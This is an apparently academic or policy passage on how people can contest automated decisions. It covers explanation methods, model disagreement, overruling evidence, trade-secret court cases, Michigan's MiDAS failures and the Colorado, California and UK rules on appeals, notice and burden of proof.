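The simple formula that LIME fits around one person can conflict with the intuition that a better record should never lower someone's chances. In the same example, the model's estimates around an applicant at 0.6 fall as *x* rises, which is backwards, and LIME's formula accurately reflects this. The model puts her chance at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, but both numbers are above the threshold, so she and everyone within 0.1 of her get the right decision. The explanation has exposed bad estimates, but they cause no bad decisions nearby. Even the conclusion that the estimates are bad requires LIME's formula to fit the model closely. The fit is perfect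 in this example but may not be in practice.

Anchors, a method published in 2018, looks for a short list of conditions that almost guarantees the model's decision for people similar to the applicant, whatever their other features. Such a list can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are enough to justify the opposite decision. On the German data, a smaller tree refused all 83 applicants in its training data who wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months and whose current accounts fell into certain categories. Someone might believe that applicants with good savings should get loans of that length. Ten of the 83 had good savings, so if that belief is right, the tree was wrong to refuse them.

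Freiesleben and colleagues claim slightly too much about this third method. They hold that such a clash proves only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but the applicant in their counterexample does not meet the conditions of the intuitive rule. If she had the savings, and savings were enough to qualify, her own refusal would be wrong. Even then, the explanation would add little to her case, because she could make the same argument knowing only that the lender had refused her.

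Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so finding one in a case similar to a person's is weak evidence that the model was wrong about her. Intuitions about what counts as a mistake can also be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract, and a very high income may come with unstable self-employment.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) are among those who prefer readable models to after-the-fact explanations, at least where such models are appropriate, and they accept that readable models can be less accurate. Readable models are not always less accurate. The smaller German tree, only three levels deep, was right in 73 per cent of test cases, more than the overgrown one. But a readable model does not protect people from false records. Being able to read our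 lender's formula does not remove a stranger's missed payment from the applicant's record.

### Wrong facts in the record

A person has the simplest case for reversal when the record about her is false. Freiesleben and colleagues set out the argument in three steps. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that the model is right, proves that her true features differ from the recorded ones, and shows that the model would have decided differently on the true features. A lender can hardly dispute the first step without doubting the model it relies on.

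To make this argument, the applicant needs to know which facts the lender used, have proof of the correct ones, and learn what the model decides when given them. She doesn't need to know how the model works. A bank statement could provide the proof, and running the model once on her corrected record would show what it decides.

Correcting a false entry does not always change the outcome. If the lender had recorded her four years in the job as three, the correction would add two points to her score and might leave her well short of approval. She would have good reason to get the record corrected, but not to have this decision reversed. In other cases, there is no single true value to prove. A self-employed person's monthly income can vary so much that the result depends on which months the lender counts.

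### When equally good models disagree

Suppose the record is accurate and the lender uses a complex model trained on past loans. Its developers had to make many choices. Some, such as the type of model, may have reflected their knowledge of lending. Others followed convention, and at least one, the random seed, was arbitrary. The seed is a number that starts off the random steps in training. A different seed might have produced a model that performs just as well overall but decides some people's cases differently, a phenomenon called predictive multiplicity.

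Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. Many define it by similar accuracy alone, but Freiesleben and colleagues also require the models to come from the same selection process, so that all are equally consistent with what the developers know.

Imagine that the lender trains ten of these models and runs our applicant's details through all of them. Six refuse her and four approve her. Only one decision can be epistemically correct for someone with her features, so some of the models must be wrong:

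| If the correct decision is to | These models are wrong | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| approve her | the six that refuse | 0.6 |
| refuse her | the four that approve | 0.4 |

Whichever answer is right, at least 40 per cent of the models are wrong about her. More generally, the chance that the selection process produces a model that is wrong about a person is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares:

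P(error) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

The result depends on several assumptions. The recorded facts must be correct. The lender's actual model must be a random product of the same process as the other models, and the lender must have no good reason to think it is better than the others. The lender must also choose the comparison models without looking at her case, because otherwise it could pick ten that agree.

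Using only a few models tends to understate the disagreement. Suppose the process produces approving and refusing models equally often, so that the true bound is 0.5. If a lender trains only two models, they will agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.5, so the lender will report 0.25 on average.

A six-to-four split does not show which answer is right, and this limits what the applicant can claim. The figure of 0.4 describes how often the lender's process goes wrong on someone like her, not the probability that this refusal is a mistake. If she is a bad risk, the refusal is right no matter how many of the other models would have approved her. The figure would still have been 0.4 if the lender had used one of the approving models. A majority vote among the ten would also confirm the refusal. Agreement among the models would not prove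 a decision correct either, because all ten learned from the same data and may share the same mistake.

She can show that the result may have depended on something unrelated to her, such as the random seed. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this a meaningful basis for contesting a decision, and want organisations to tell people how much disagreement there was in their case. It seems a good reason to review her application by some other means, but it is a weak reason to reverse the decision without a review.

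The spread of the models' estimates can guide that second look. If the threshold is 0.5 and the ten estimates lie between 0.48 and 0.52, the models agree about the applicant and she is a borderline case. If the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.9, the models have little information about people like her, and more information could make a large difference.

### Facts the model never saw

A model uses only the features its developers chose. A decision can be epistemically correct on those features and still look wrong once someone adds another fact, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. For example, a student whom software has flagged for cheating might produce handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history of her essay. These add evidence that the software didn't use, but they don't show that it analysed the essay incorrectly.

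Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to a principle that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947, that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. An invented example shows why this usually helps. A lender requires a 50 per cent chance of repayment before it approves a loan. It has 100 applicants with identical features, 40 of whom would repay, so it refuses them all and makes 40 mistakes. It then learns that 20 of the applicants have a signed contract for a permanent job, and that 18 of these would repay. If it approves those 20 and refuses the other 80, it makes 2 mistakes in the first group and 22 in the second, or 24 in total.

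Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that better evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes, provided the model makes the best possible use of it. The proof holds only for a decision threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and 170 out of 200 similar applicants would repay. It approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 100 people of whom 95 would repay and 100 of whom 75 would repay. The lender now refuses the second group and makes 80 mistakes, 75 of them refusals of people who would have repaid. By its own standard the lender is better off, because an 80 per cent threshold implies that it considers an unpaid loan four times as bad as a lost customer, but the applicants as a group are worse off. This is a reason to let people offer extra facts about themselves, but not a reason for lenders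 to collect more data on everyone.

Overruling evidence comes closest to showing that a decision was normatively wrong, but it is also the hardest kind to use. The organisation has never trained a model on drafts or job contracts, so it cannot calculate how much they should count. The applicant has to explain why they matter, and the two sides usually end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think organisations should be most open to such evidence when their model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person. Even then, some wrong refusals cannot be proved wrong with the evidence available today, such as refusing a loan to an applicant who will repay it only because she is going to win the lottery.

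### Enough to start a review

An explanation may be useful even if it can't overturn a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision. Their account of contestability requires only the first, which they define as evidence that shows a serious possibility of error. How much evidence that takes depends on the setting and its rules.

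The German applicant who should have asked for 38 more has a good case under this lower standard. Neither she nor the lender knows whether the refusal was wrong, but the lender could easily find out, and the result is odd enough to justify a check. If she had to prove the error first, she would be doing the reviewer's work.

Huang and Grote's example of Yaojun shows how an explanation can point a person towards overruling evidence. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have if he weren't vegan. This rule makes sense in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that puts him at risk from too much iron, not too little. If the model is right about 95 per cent of people, he now has a reason to think he is among the other 5 per cent. To see this, he has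 to know about iron, anaemia and his own illness, and the hospital has to give him the explanation that mentions his diet.

In discrimination cases, by contrast, a counterfactual can be direct evidence for the complaint, rather than just a clue to some other error. If an employer's model would have offered an applicant an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, that is evidence for her complaint that race affected the decision. Her complaint doesn't depend on whether the model was right about how well she would do the job.

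Most discrimination cases are less clear. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, would have had to show that a better personality test score would have got him an interview, that his score was linked to his disorder, and that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs that could support this last point. Another applicant with the same score and explanation might have had none. Models can also discriminate by race through substitutes such as postcodes, so changing a person's recorded race may not change the decision even where race affects it.

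Besides information about the model, people contesting a decision can use information about the rules that justify it and about how others were treated. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A bank that says it refused a loan because of the applicant's age has explained the refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to cite a permissible rule, such as a requirement that customers finish repaying before they retire. The applicant could then argue that the bank had misapplied the rule, chosen the wrong rule or wrongly counted her adult children as dependants. She might also object that the bank had approved someone with the same record, but for that she would need information about other customers, which an explanation of her own case does not contain.

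Dignum and colleagues also propose dividing the burden of proof by treating a dispute as a dialogue. The organisation first asserts, without giving a reason, that it should reject a loan, for example. Even an applicant who knows almost nothing about the decision can answer by asserting the opposite, and the organisation then has to give a reason. She can dispute that reason by offering a stronger argument or by questioning the facts behind it. The side that runs out of strong enough arguments loses.

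### Selective explanations

Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, so an organisation can choose the one that suits it. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking. Our lender can truthfully tell the applicant that she needed 800 euros more a month. If its staff knew that their system often confused people with similar names, they could avoid complaints by giving only accurate explanations that never mentioned missed payments.

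Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps a person understand why the organisation decided as it did. Huang and Grote think people need more than this to contest a decision. Suppose an applicant called Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Even if his lack of experience is the main reason by any technical measure, he should be able to object that a white applicant with the same record would have been hired. Huang and Grote would therefore let people rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change would also have altered the result.

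If organisations had to disclose every relevant counterfactual, the list would grow quickly with the number of features. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing race and sex together as well as separately. With two values per feature, two features require three tests, five require 31 and ten require 1,023. Even then, the list would omit counterfactuals that matter only because of something in a person's life that the organisation doesn't know about.

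### What-if queries

Huang and Grote would instead let people make what-if queries, in which a person supplies a set of feature values and learns what the model would decide. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend allowing these queries, mainly so that people can test the effect of correcting a false record. Because people choose which questions to ask, the organisation has less room to explain selectively. They can also use facts that only they know, as Behm could have done with his diagnosis.

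A person's knowledge of her own life may not be enough to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with unexplained headaches whose doctor asks whether anything has changed recently. The patient knows all the facts but not which of them matter. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a summary of the features that usually influence the model most, and providing case workers who know the model, the law and previous disputes. If the number of queries is limited, a case worker could help a person decide whether to test the most likely errors first or spread her queries across different kinds of error.

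Selbst and Barocas warn that experimenting with a model can also mislead people. Someone who tries a few values will tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits the results, typically one in which a few features matter and each always works in the same direction. That rule may be about right for a simple model, but if the model is complex, they may feel reassured by a rule that is wrong. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to understand the whole model, but it matters less to our applicant, who only wants to know what the lender would have decided with one missed payment instead of two.

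Queries may also be useful when an organisation asks a language model to decide a case and write out its reasons. Douglas counts language models among the systems that are too complex for anyone to trace from input to output. The written reasons are not guaranteed to describe what produced the decision. If the written reason for refusing someone is her low income, a reviewer can raise the income, change nothing else and run the case again several times. Continued refusals would show that low income was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not an obstacle at all.

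Companies worry that queries will let outsiders copy their models. This fear is realistic for a simple formula if the answers include scores. Our applicant knows that she scored 52. She could ask what she would have scored with 1,000 euros more a month, with one missed payment, and with five years in her job. From the three answers, 62, 60 and 54, she could work out all three weights and then the starting value of 30, which together make up the entire formula. If the lender answered only "approved" or "refused", she would learn far less about the formula and still get what she needs to contest the decision.

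The form of the answer therefore matters as much as the number of queries. Freiesleben and colleagues define a kind of access that would return the model's estimated probability, which reveals more than a yes or no. Huang and Grote focus on limiting the number of queries, partly because outsiders could also use the answers to infer sensitive information. They admit that a limit makes it harder for people to find what they need, and would adjust it depending on what is at stake.

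Another objection is that people who know how a model works can game it. Huang and Grote add that people who already have advantages can usually do this more easily. The risk depends on the feature. If applicants learned that an employer favoured people who had installed their own web browser, they could all install one in a few minutes. But a person who contests a decision because of a false record has to prove the true facts, so she gains nothing by inventing a higher income in a query. Gaming is therefore a better reason to check what people submit than to refuse to answer their questions.

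### Trade secrets in Houston and Vienna

Courts have already dealt with organisations that withheld information people needed to challenge a decision. The Houston Independent School District used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers, and ended some of their contracts because of it. The private company that designed EVAAS treated its source code and method as trade secrets and would not release them. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, report that twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this violated the teachers' constitutional right to due process. Without more information, the teachers could not meaningfully challenge the loss of their jobs.

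The teachers can make this argument by showing that they had no way to check their scores, without having to show that any particular score was wrong. But the constitutional right protects people against public bodies such as a school district, so a private lender's customers would need a different legal basis.

Lyons and colleagues look to Australian administrative law for an idea of what organisations could provide. People affected by certain government decisions can request a statement of reasons, which sets out the findings of fact, the evidence for those findings and the reasons for the decision. Lyons and colleagues expect that an organisation with an opaque model would struggle to produce the reasons. The findings and the evidence should be much easier to produce, and they would have been enough for our applicant, because a lender that had to say where it got the record of the second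 missed payment would have led her to the other customer's account.

The Austrian phone customer, known in the proceedings as CK, received an explanation that seemed to be for a different result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

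An Austrian court appointed an expert to say what the woman would need to check the agency's account of her score. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which it treated different facts alike. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare them with her own.

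The EU court did not adopt this list as a general standard. It held that the information is mainly meant to enable people to express their point of view and contest the decision, and that neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough for this. If the Austrian court confirms that the two results differed, the agency has to explain the difference. CK can also demand the credit profile that the agency actually supplied to the phone company. The right to check that the underlying data are correct comes from a separate part of Article 15 of the GDPR, so an organisation cannot satisfy it with an explanation alone.

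Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a country cannot set such a rule in advance, because a court or supervisory authority has to weigh the interests in each case. The same applies to other people's data. For comparisons like the ones the expert wanted, a judge could examine the other customers' scores without CK seeing them.

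Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already entitle people to all the evidence they recommend. The argument is strongest for recorded facts, which the right of access plainly covers. It is plausible for overruling evidence, because Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view, and that right would mean little if the organisation could ignore what they said. It is weakest for predictive multiplicity, where the researchers rely on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on a recital under which organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors. The court did not discuss disagreement between models.

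The court also suggested that a counterfactual could be enough, which leaves organisations an easy option. If the organisation chooses which counterfactual to give, the one it picks may reveal nothing about the error. A national court that takes the purpose of the right seriously could ask for more. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that supplying the evidence they propose could be expensive, since an organisation might have to train extra models, answer queries and consider whatever people submit. They reply that an organisation unable to support people who contest its decisions should perhaps not automate those decisions.

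## How to set up a route for contesting a decision

The loan applicant has a bank statement showing that one of the missed payments isn't hers. To use it, she has to know where to send it, and someone at the lender has to read it and answer. Either the law or the lender must arrange this before she complains, and there are several ways to do it.

### How much to fix in advance

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify systems for contesting decisions by two features. One is whether the law lays down specific rules, such as a reply within 30 days, or a general standard, such as a reply within a reasonable time. The other is whether it prescribes only a procedure or also settles the grounds on which a complaint should succeed. They discuss an existing example of each combination:

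| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | US notices to take down copyrighted material | US disputes over credit card bills |
| Standards | Article 22 of the GDPR | EU requests to remove search results about a person |

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which covers credit cards, comes closest to what our applicant needs. A customer has 60 days to report an error in writing. The card company must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then it can't collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error, so a customer can usually tell without a lawyer whether her complaint qualifies. Copyright notices also follow fixed rules, but the website hosting the material never has to judge who is right. It removes the material when someone complains,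 and restores it after 10 to 14 business days if the person who posted it objects and the complainant doesn't sue.

Rules suit disputes that are common and similar. They work less well when a person relies on a fact that nobody anticipated, such as the blood disorder that made a hospital's prediction wrong for Yaojun. A standard can cover such cases, but somebody has to interpret it, and under Article 22 the organisation whose decision is in dispute does so first. It seems best to use rules for the steps, such as deadlines and the duty to reply, and a standard for the merits.

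In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on an AI ethics framework that made contestability one of its eight principles. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 of 116 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies. Most came from companies and academics, so they are a poor guide to what decision subjects want. The submitters mainly asked for the procedures that already exist for human decisions. They described much the same steps: a person learns of the decision and how to contest it, gets an explanation, asks for a review and receives a new decision. None described how a person would ask for the review, for example by online form or letter.

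Colorado has since had to work out such details. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law published draft rules in August, revised them in October and adopted a version on 19 November that is not yet final. The August draft has been superseded, but it is still useful because it proposes how to make most of the choices an organisation faces.

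### Notice, and how Michigan got it wrong

An organisation can tell people about automation before it decides, after it decides, or both. Early notice lets a person apply elsewhere or mention something unusual about her case. But she doesn't know whether she will have a complaint, and she may skip the notice as she would any other terms and conditions. Notice after an adverse decision reaches fewer people but is more useful to each of them, provided it includes a way to respond. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of the 230 had trouble appealing, often because the platform had given them no instructions or never replied.

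In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, and could make a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. One method was to spread the income an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks, much as the Australian welfare software did with yearly income. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other nine weeks. MiDAS would spread her pay over all 13 weeks, at $100 a week, so her nine truthful reports would look false.

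*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, sets out the claimants' account of what happened next. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the person's account on the agency's website, which many people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. The questionnaire did not explain what had raised the suspicion. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system treated her silence as grounds for finding fraud. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

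The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

Sending the questionnaire by post would have solved only part of the problem, because a claimant who opened it still wouldn't have known what to dispute. If the agency had written, "Your employer reported 1,300 dollars for this quarter, and we assumed that you earned 100 dollars of it each week," the woman in the example could have seen the mistake at once. The agency should also have treated silence as a sign that its message might not have arrived, because treating silence as guilt rewards an organisation for sending notices that nobody reads.

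Colorado's Act requires notice before a decision and after an adverse one. A prominent public notice or a link is enough beforehand. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must send the person a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it, and explain their rights and how to use them.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added much more:

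- The organisation would have to write to the person by two channels, such as email and post, if it had both.
- It would have to give the principal reasons specifically. "Credit score and length of employment" would do, but a reference to "internal standards" would not.
- If a score was one of the reasons, it would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it.
- If information was missing, it would have to say what it needed.
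- If the decision cut an existing benefit, it would have to give the date on which the cut took effect.

The draft counted notice as given once the organisation had sent it to the last known address, so a person whose address was out of date could still miss it. Sending notice through two channels makes this less likely. The Michigan agency could have done this, since it had postal addresses for the people it was accusing.

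The draft would also have required the lender to name every source of our applicant's data if she asked, including a data broker and whoever had supplied the broker. That would have helped her more than any explanation of the score. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the October draft's version of this rule in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber argued that organisations with many suppliers cannot trace data that far, and wanted them to name only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". As a fallback, it proposed that organisations name only the source that supplied them directly.

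The fallback would be enough for many people. If the lender names the credit agency it bought the record from, the applicant can ask that agency where it got its record of the second missed payment. If the lender gave only a category, such as "credit agencies", she would have to write to every credit agency in the country to find the right one.

### Who may contest a decision

Someone who has just lost her income may be too ill, frightened or busy to complain. Submitters to the Australian consultation suggested that lawyers, public bodies and other groups should be able to contest a decision on a person's behalf. Several also wanted class actions, in which many people sue together, because a system is more likely to harm someone as a member of a group than as an individual. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner proposed letting people contest a system that might affect them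 in the future.

Letting a friend or adviser contest a decision on someone's behalf is easy to justify. The main risk is that a stranger could use this route to obtain the person's private data. The August draft in Colorado would have required organisations to check that a request came from the person herself or from a guardian with legal authority to act for her. An adviser at a debt charity could presumably have helped her fill in the form but not filed it in the charity's name. Requiring a signed authorisation instead would give similar protection and exclude fewer people. Article 80 of the GDPR takes this approach, letting people authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints to regulators and courts for them.

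Complaints by groups can also reveal a shared cause. If our lender confuses people with similar names, each of them sees only one strange entry on her own record. An organisation that collects 40 such complaints can see that the matching software is at fault. But a group may care more about changing the system than about getting one member her loan quickly. A lender can serve both aims by answering each person on the normal timetable and dealing with the common cause separately.

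Small obstacles also affect who contests a decision. The August draft would have barred organisations from charging for an identity check or requiring people to create an account to complain, and would have required organisations to accept requests at any hour.

### What people may contest

Our applicant could object to four different things:

- The data: one of the missed payments isn't hers.
- The result: her record is accurate, but the lender is wrong to think she won't repay.
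- The rule: eight points is too much to deduct for a missed payment.
- The use of the system: a person should decide who gets a loan, not a formula.

The Australian government proposed that people should be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Microsoft argued in its submission that this was too narrow and that the whole AI system should be open to challenge. Others wanted to include the training data, the decision rules, the role of any human decision-maker and effects on groups. Many doubted that individuals could bring such challenges alone, because they would need to understand how the system worked.

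People raise these larger objections whether or not the form has a space for them. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios asked people to write appeals against a Facebook moderation decision. Participants disputed the decision, but they also questioned the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the consistency of the system as a whole.

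A complaints clerk can correct a false entry, but cannot change the scoring formula for every customer. If the lender allows complaints only about data, its procedure will be quick, but anyone with another objection will get an answer that doesn't address it. If it sends every kind of complaint to the same clerk, the clerk will have to reject most of the larger ones. The lender could instead accept all four kinds through one form and send each to someone with the power to act on it. Our applicant's complaint would go to the clerk, and a complaint about the eight points would go to whoever sets the formula.

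Colorado's August draft did not go this far. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. A reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence. The customer could get a malfunction corrected this way, but nobody would have to consider whether the threshold made sense.

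Objections to a rule are also easier to act on before an organisation starts using it. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, combines other researchers' proposals into a framework of five system features and six working practices. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let decision subjects or outsiders examine the system. The practices include bringing disagreements about the system into the open during development. If the lender had shown its formula to some borrowers and debt advisers before using it, one of them might have asked how the lender knew whose missed payments the formula was counting. The framework comes from a literature review, so it is better evidence of what researchers recommend than of what works.

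### Whether the decision stands in the meantime

If an agency stops someone's benefits and takes four months to admit a mistake, that person may have lost their home by then. But if it keeps paying during the review, it may never recover the money from people whose benefits it was right to stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state cut off welfare payments, because people who qualified had nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much another procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

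A simplified version of this test fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that a contested decision is wrong, *H* the harm to a person who goes without something she should have had, and *C* the organisation's loss if it keeps providing something it was right to withdraw. Suspending the decision does less damage on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the Michigan cases that the agency reviewed, *p*, the probability that collection was wrongful, was 0.93. Even if wrongful collection harmed a claimant only a tenth as much as delaying a rightful collection harmed the agency, the agency should have held off collecting, because 0.93 × 0.1 (0.093) is more than 0.07 × 1 (0.07). An organisation rarely knows *p* in advance but can estimate it from earlier complaints.

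A lender that can collect a disputed debt during the review loses nothing by being slow. But if it has to wait for the outcome, some customers will dispute debts they know they owe to delay payment. The credit card law limits this by freezing only the disputed amount, and only temporarily.

Suspending the decision doesn't help our applicant, because she doesn't have the loan yet. People in her position need the organisation to keep the opportunity open, for example by holding an interest rate or leaving a flat unlet for a few days. An employer with one vacancy can't do this for long without harming another applicant, so a fast review is the only real protection in that case.

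Colorado's August draft would have suspended an adverse decision "where possible" while the organisation corrected false data. The suspension would have applied only to complaints about data, which are usually the quickest to settle and so the least burdensome to wait for.

### Who has to prove what

Our applicant can prove her case with a bank statement, but many people would have to prove that something never happened. If a database wrongly links a tenant to an eviction in another city, she may have no document showing that she never lived there. The organisation or its supplier should at least know where the entry came from.

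Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rule on corrections, whoever introduced a fact had to be able to support it. If an organisation got data about a person from someone else and had no documents to support it, the organisation would have to accept her word that the data was wrong. It could ask her for documents if it needed them, but would have to explain why. It could also refuse requests it had good reason to think fraudulent.

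This is a fair division, though much depends on what counts as a document. If a printout from the credit agency is enough, the lender can always produce one, and the applicant must again prove that the agency is wrong. Requiring the lender to show something that links the payment to the applicant, such as an account number or an address, would exclude the namesake's payment.

The same question arises over whether a person has any right to contest at all. Employers often reply that a recruiter made the decision and the software only advised. The rules Colorado adopted in November presume that a score or ranking influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding, Staney reports. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently examined substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to disagree. The Chamber of Commerce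 had objected to a presumption in the October draft because it would cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but such a reviewer can keep notes, while a rejected applicant cannot find out what the recruiter looked at.

### Deadlines and replies

A short deadline for complaints lets an organisation close its files and lets other people rely on the result, which matters if someone else has been given the job. It also excludes people who were ill, were away or needed time to find a document. The deadline therefore has to run from the day the person could have known about the decision, and the organisation should be able to extend it for a good reason. A deadline of ten days from when a message is posted on a website, as in Michigan, doesn't meet the first requirement, because the person may not have been able to know about the decision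 by then.

Organisations need deadlines as well. Under the rules Colorado adopted, according to Staney, an employer must tell a rejected applicant about the software's role within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15. If she asks for a human review, the employer must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. If the employer takes all the time allowed and she replies each time on the same day, she gets the first notice on day 30, the further information on day 45 and the result of the review on day 90. A 90-day wait may be tolerable for a scholarship that starts next year, but a flat or a job will usually have gone to someone else by then.

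A single deadline for every complaint makes little sense, because correcting an entry and rerunning a formula takes minutes, while examining a new kind of evidence may take weeks. The lender could promise our applicant an answer within a few days and keep the full 45 days for cases that require judgement.

The reply should address what the person said. "We have reviewed your application and our decision remains the same" could answer any complaint, and it gives her no way to tell whether anyone opened the bank statement. A proper reply would read, "You told us that the missed payment in March wasn't yours. The credit agency has confirmed this. We have removed it, your score is now 60, and we have approved the loan." If the lender still refused, she would need the same detail to decide whether to take the matter further. In *Making review rights usable* (2026), Contestability's comment on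 the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific to the decision and for records of what reviewers considered. Such records would also help an outside body that later judged the review.

Writing reasons takes staff time, so an organisation with thousands of complaints will want to use templates. Templates do little harm if they require the reviewer to state the point the person raised, the evidence they checked and the finding.

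### Going outside the organisation

The organisation that made a decision can usually reverse it fastest, because it has the records and the authority. But it may have reasons not to find its own mistakes, so respondents to the Australian consultation often also wanted an independent body. The Law Council of Australia suggested that a complaint about a public body should go first to internal review, then to an independent regulator and then to the courts. For private companies, it proposed internal dispute resolution followed by a regulator. Adobe warned that internal reviews could burden small businesses. Other respondents described the courts as slow and expensive, and legal aid as underfunded.

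Only some outside bodies can change a decision about one person. A regulator may investigate and fine a lender without looking at our applicant's file. An ombudsman, an official who settles individual complaints, can do more for her. In the UK, a financial company generally has eight weeks to give its final response to a complaint. The customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge, and if she accepts its decision, the company must follow it. An ombudsman is less likely than a regulator to discover that the lender has confused hundreds of other customers, which is a reason to have both.

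Letting people go straight to the outside body would save some time for those with a hostile lender, but it would also overload that body with errors that a clerk could have fixed in minutes. Requiring people to complain to the lender first works only if they can go to the outside body after a set time, even if the lender hasn't answered.

### Whether people feel more in control

The Facebook study mentioned above was mainly an online experiment on the design of appeals. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios gave participants an unfavourable moderation decision, with different forms of appeal or none. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision and how much control participants felt they had. None of the forms of appeal scored better on these measures than having no appeal.

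Participants in later studies valued appeals more. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested a loan scenario on 267 people in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). People considered the procedure fairer when they could contest the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes, and participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result.

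These results are compatible, because people may want a good appeal and still expect nothing from one that Facebook runs, and a bank may seem more likely than Facebook to follow its own procedure. In 2021 Vaccaro and other colleagues held design workshops with people from communities that had had problems with content moderation. Participants asked for representation, better communication and more compassion, which a redesigned form alone cannot provide.

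These studies give us reason to doubt that an appeal button would win people's trust. But they all measured opinions, so they don't show whether it would get our applicant her loan. An appeal can make people feel better without ever changing a decision, and a form that people distrust may still get many decisions reversed.

### Colorado, California and the UK

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. The UK has taken a third approach in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR.

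| | Colorado | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Software materially influences the decision | Software decides without qualified human involvement | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Notice beforehand | A short public notice is enough | Detailed notice when or before the business collects the data | General duty to disclose automated decision-making |
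| After an adverse decision | Disclosure within 30 days | Information on request | Information about the decision |
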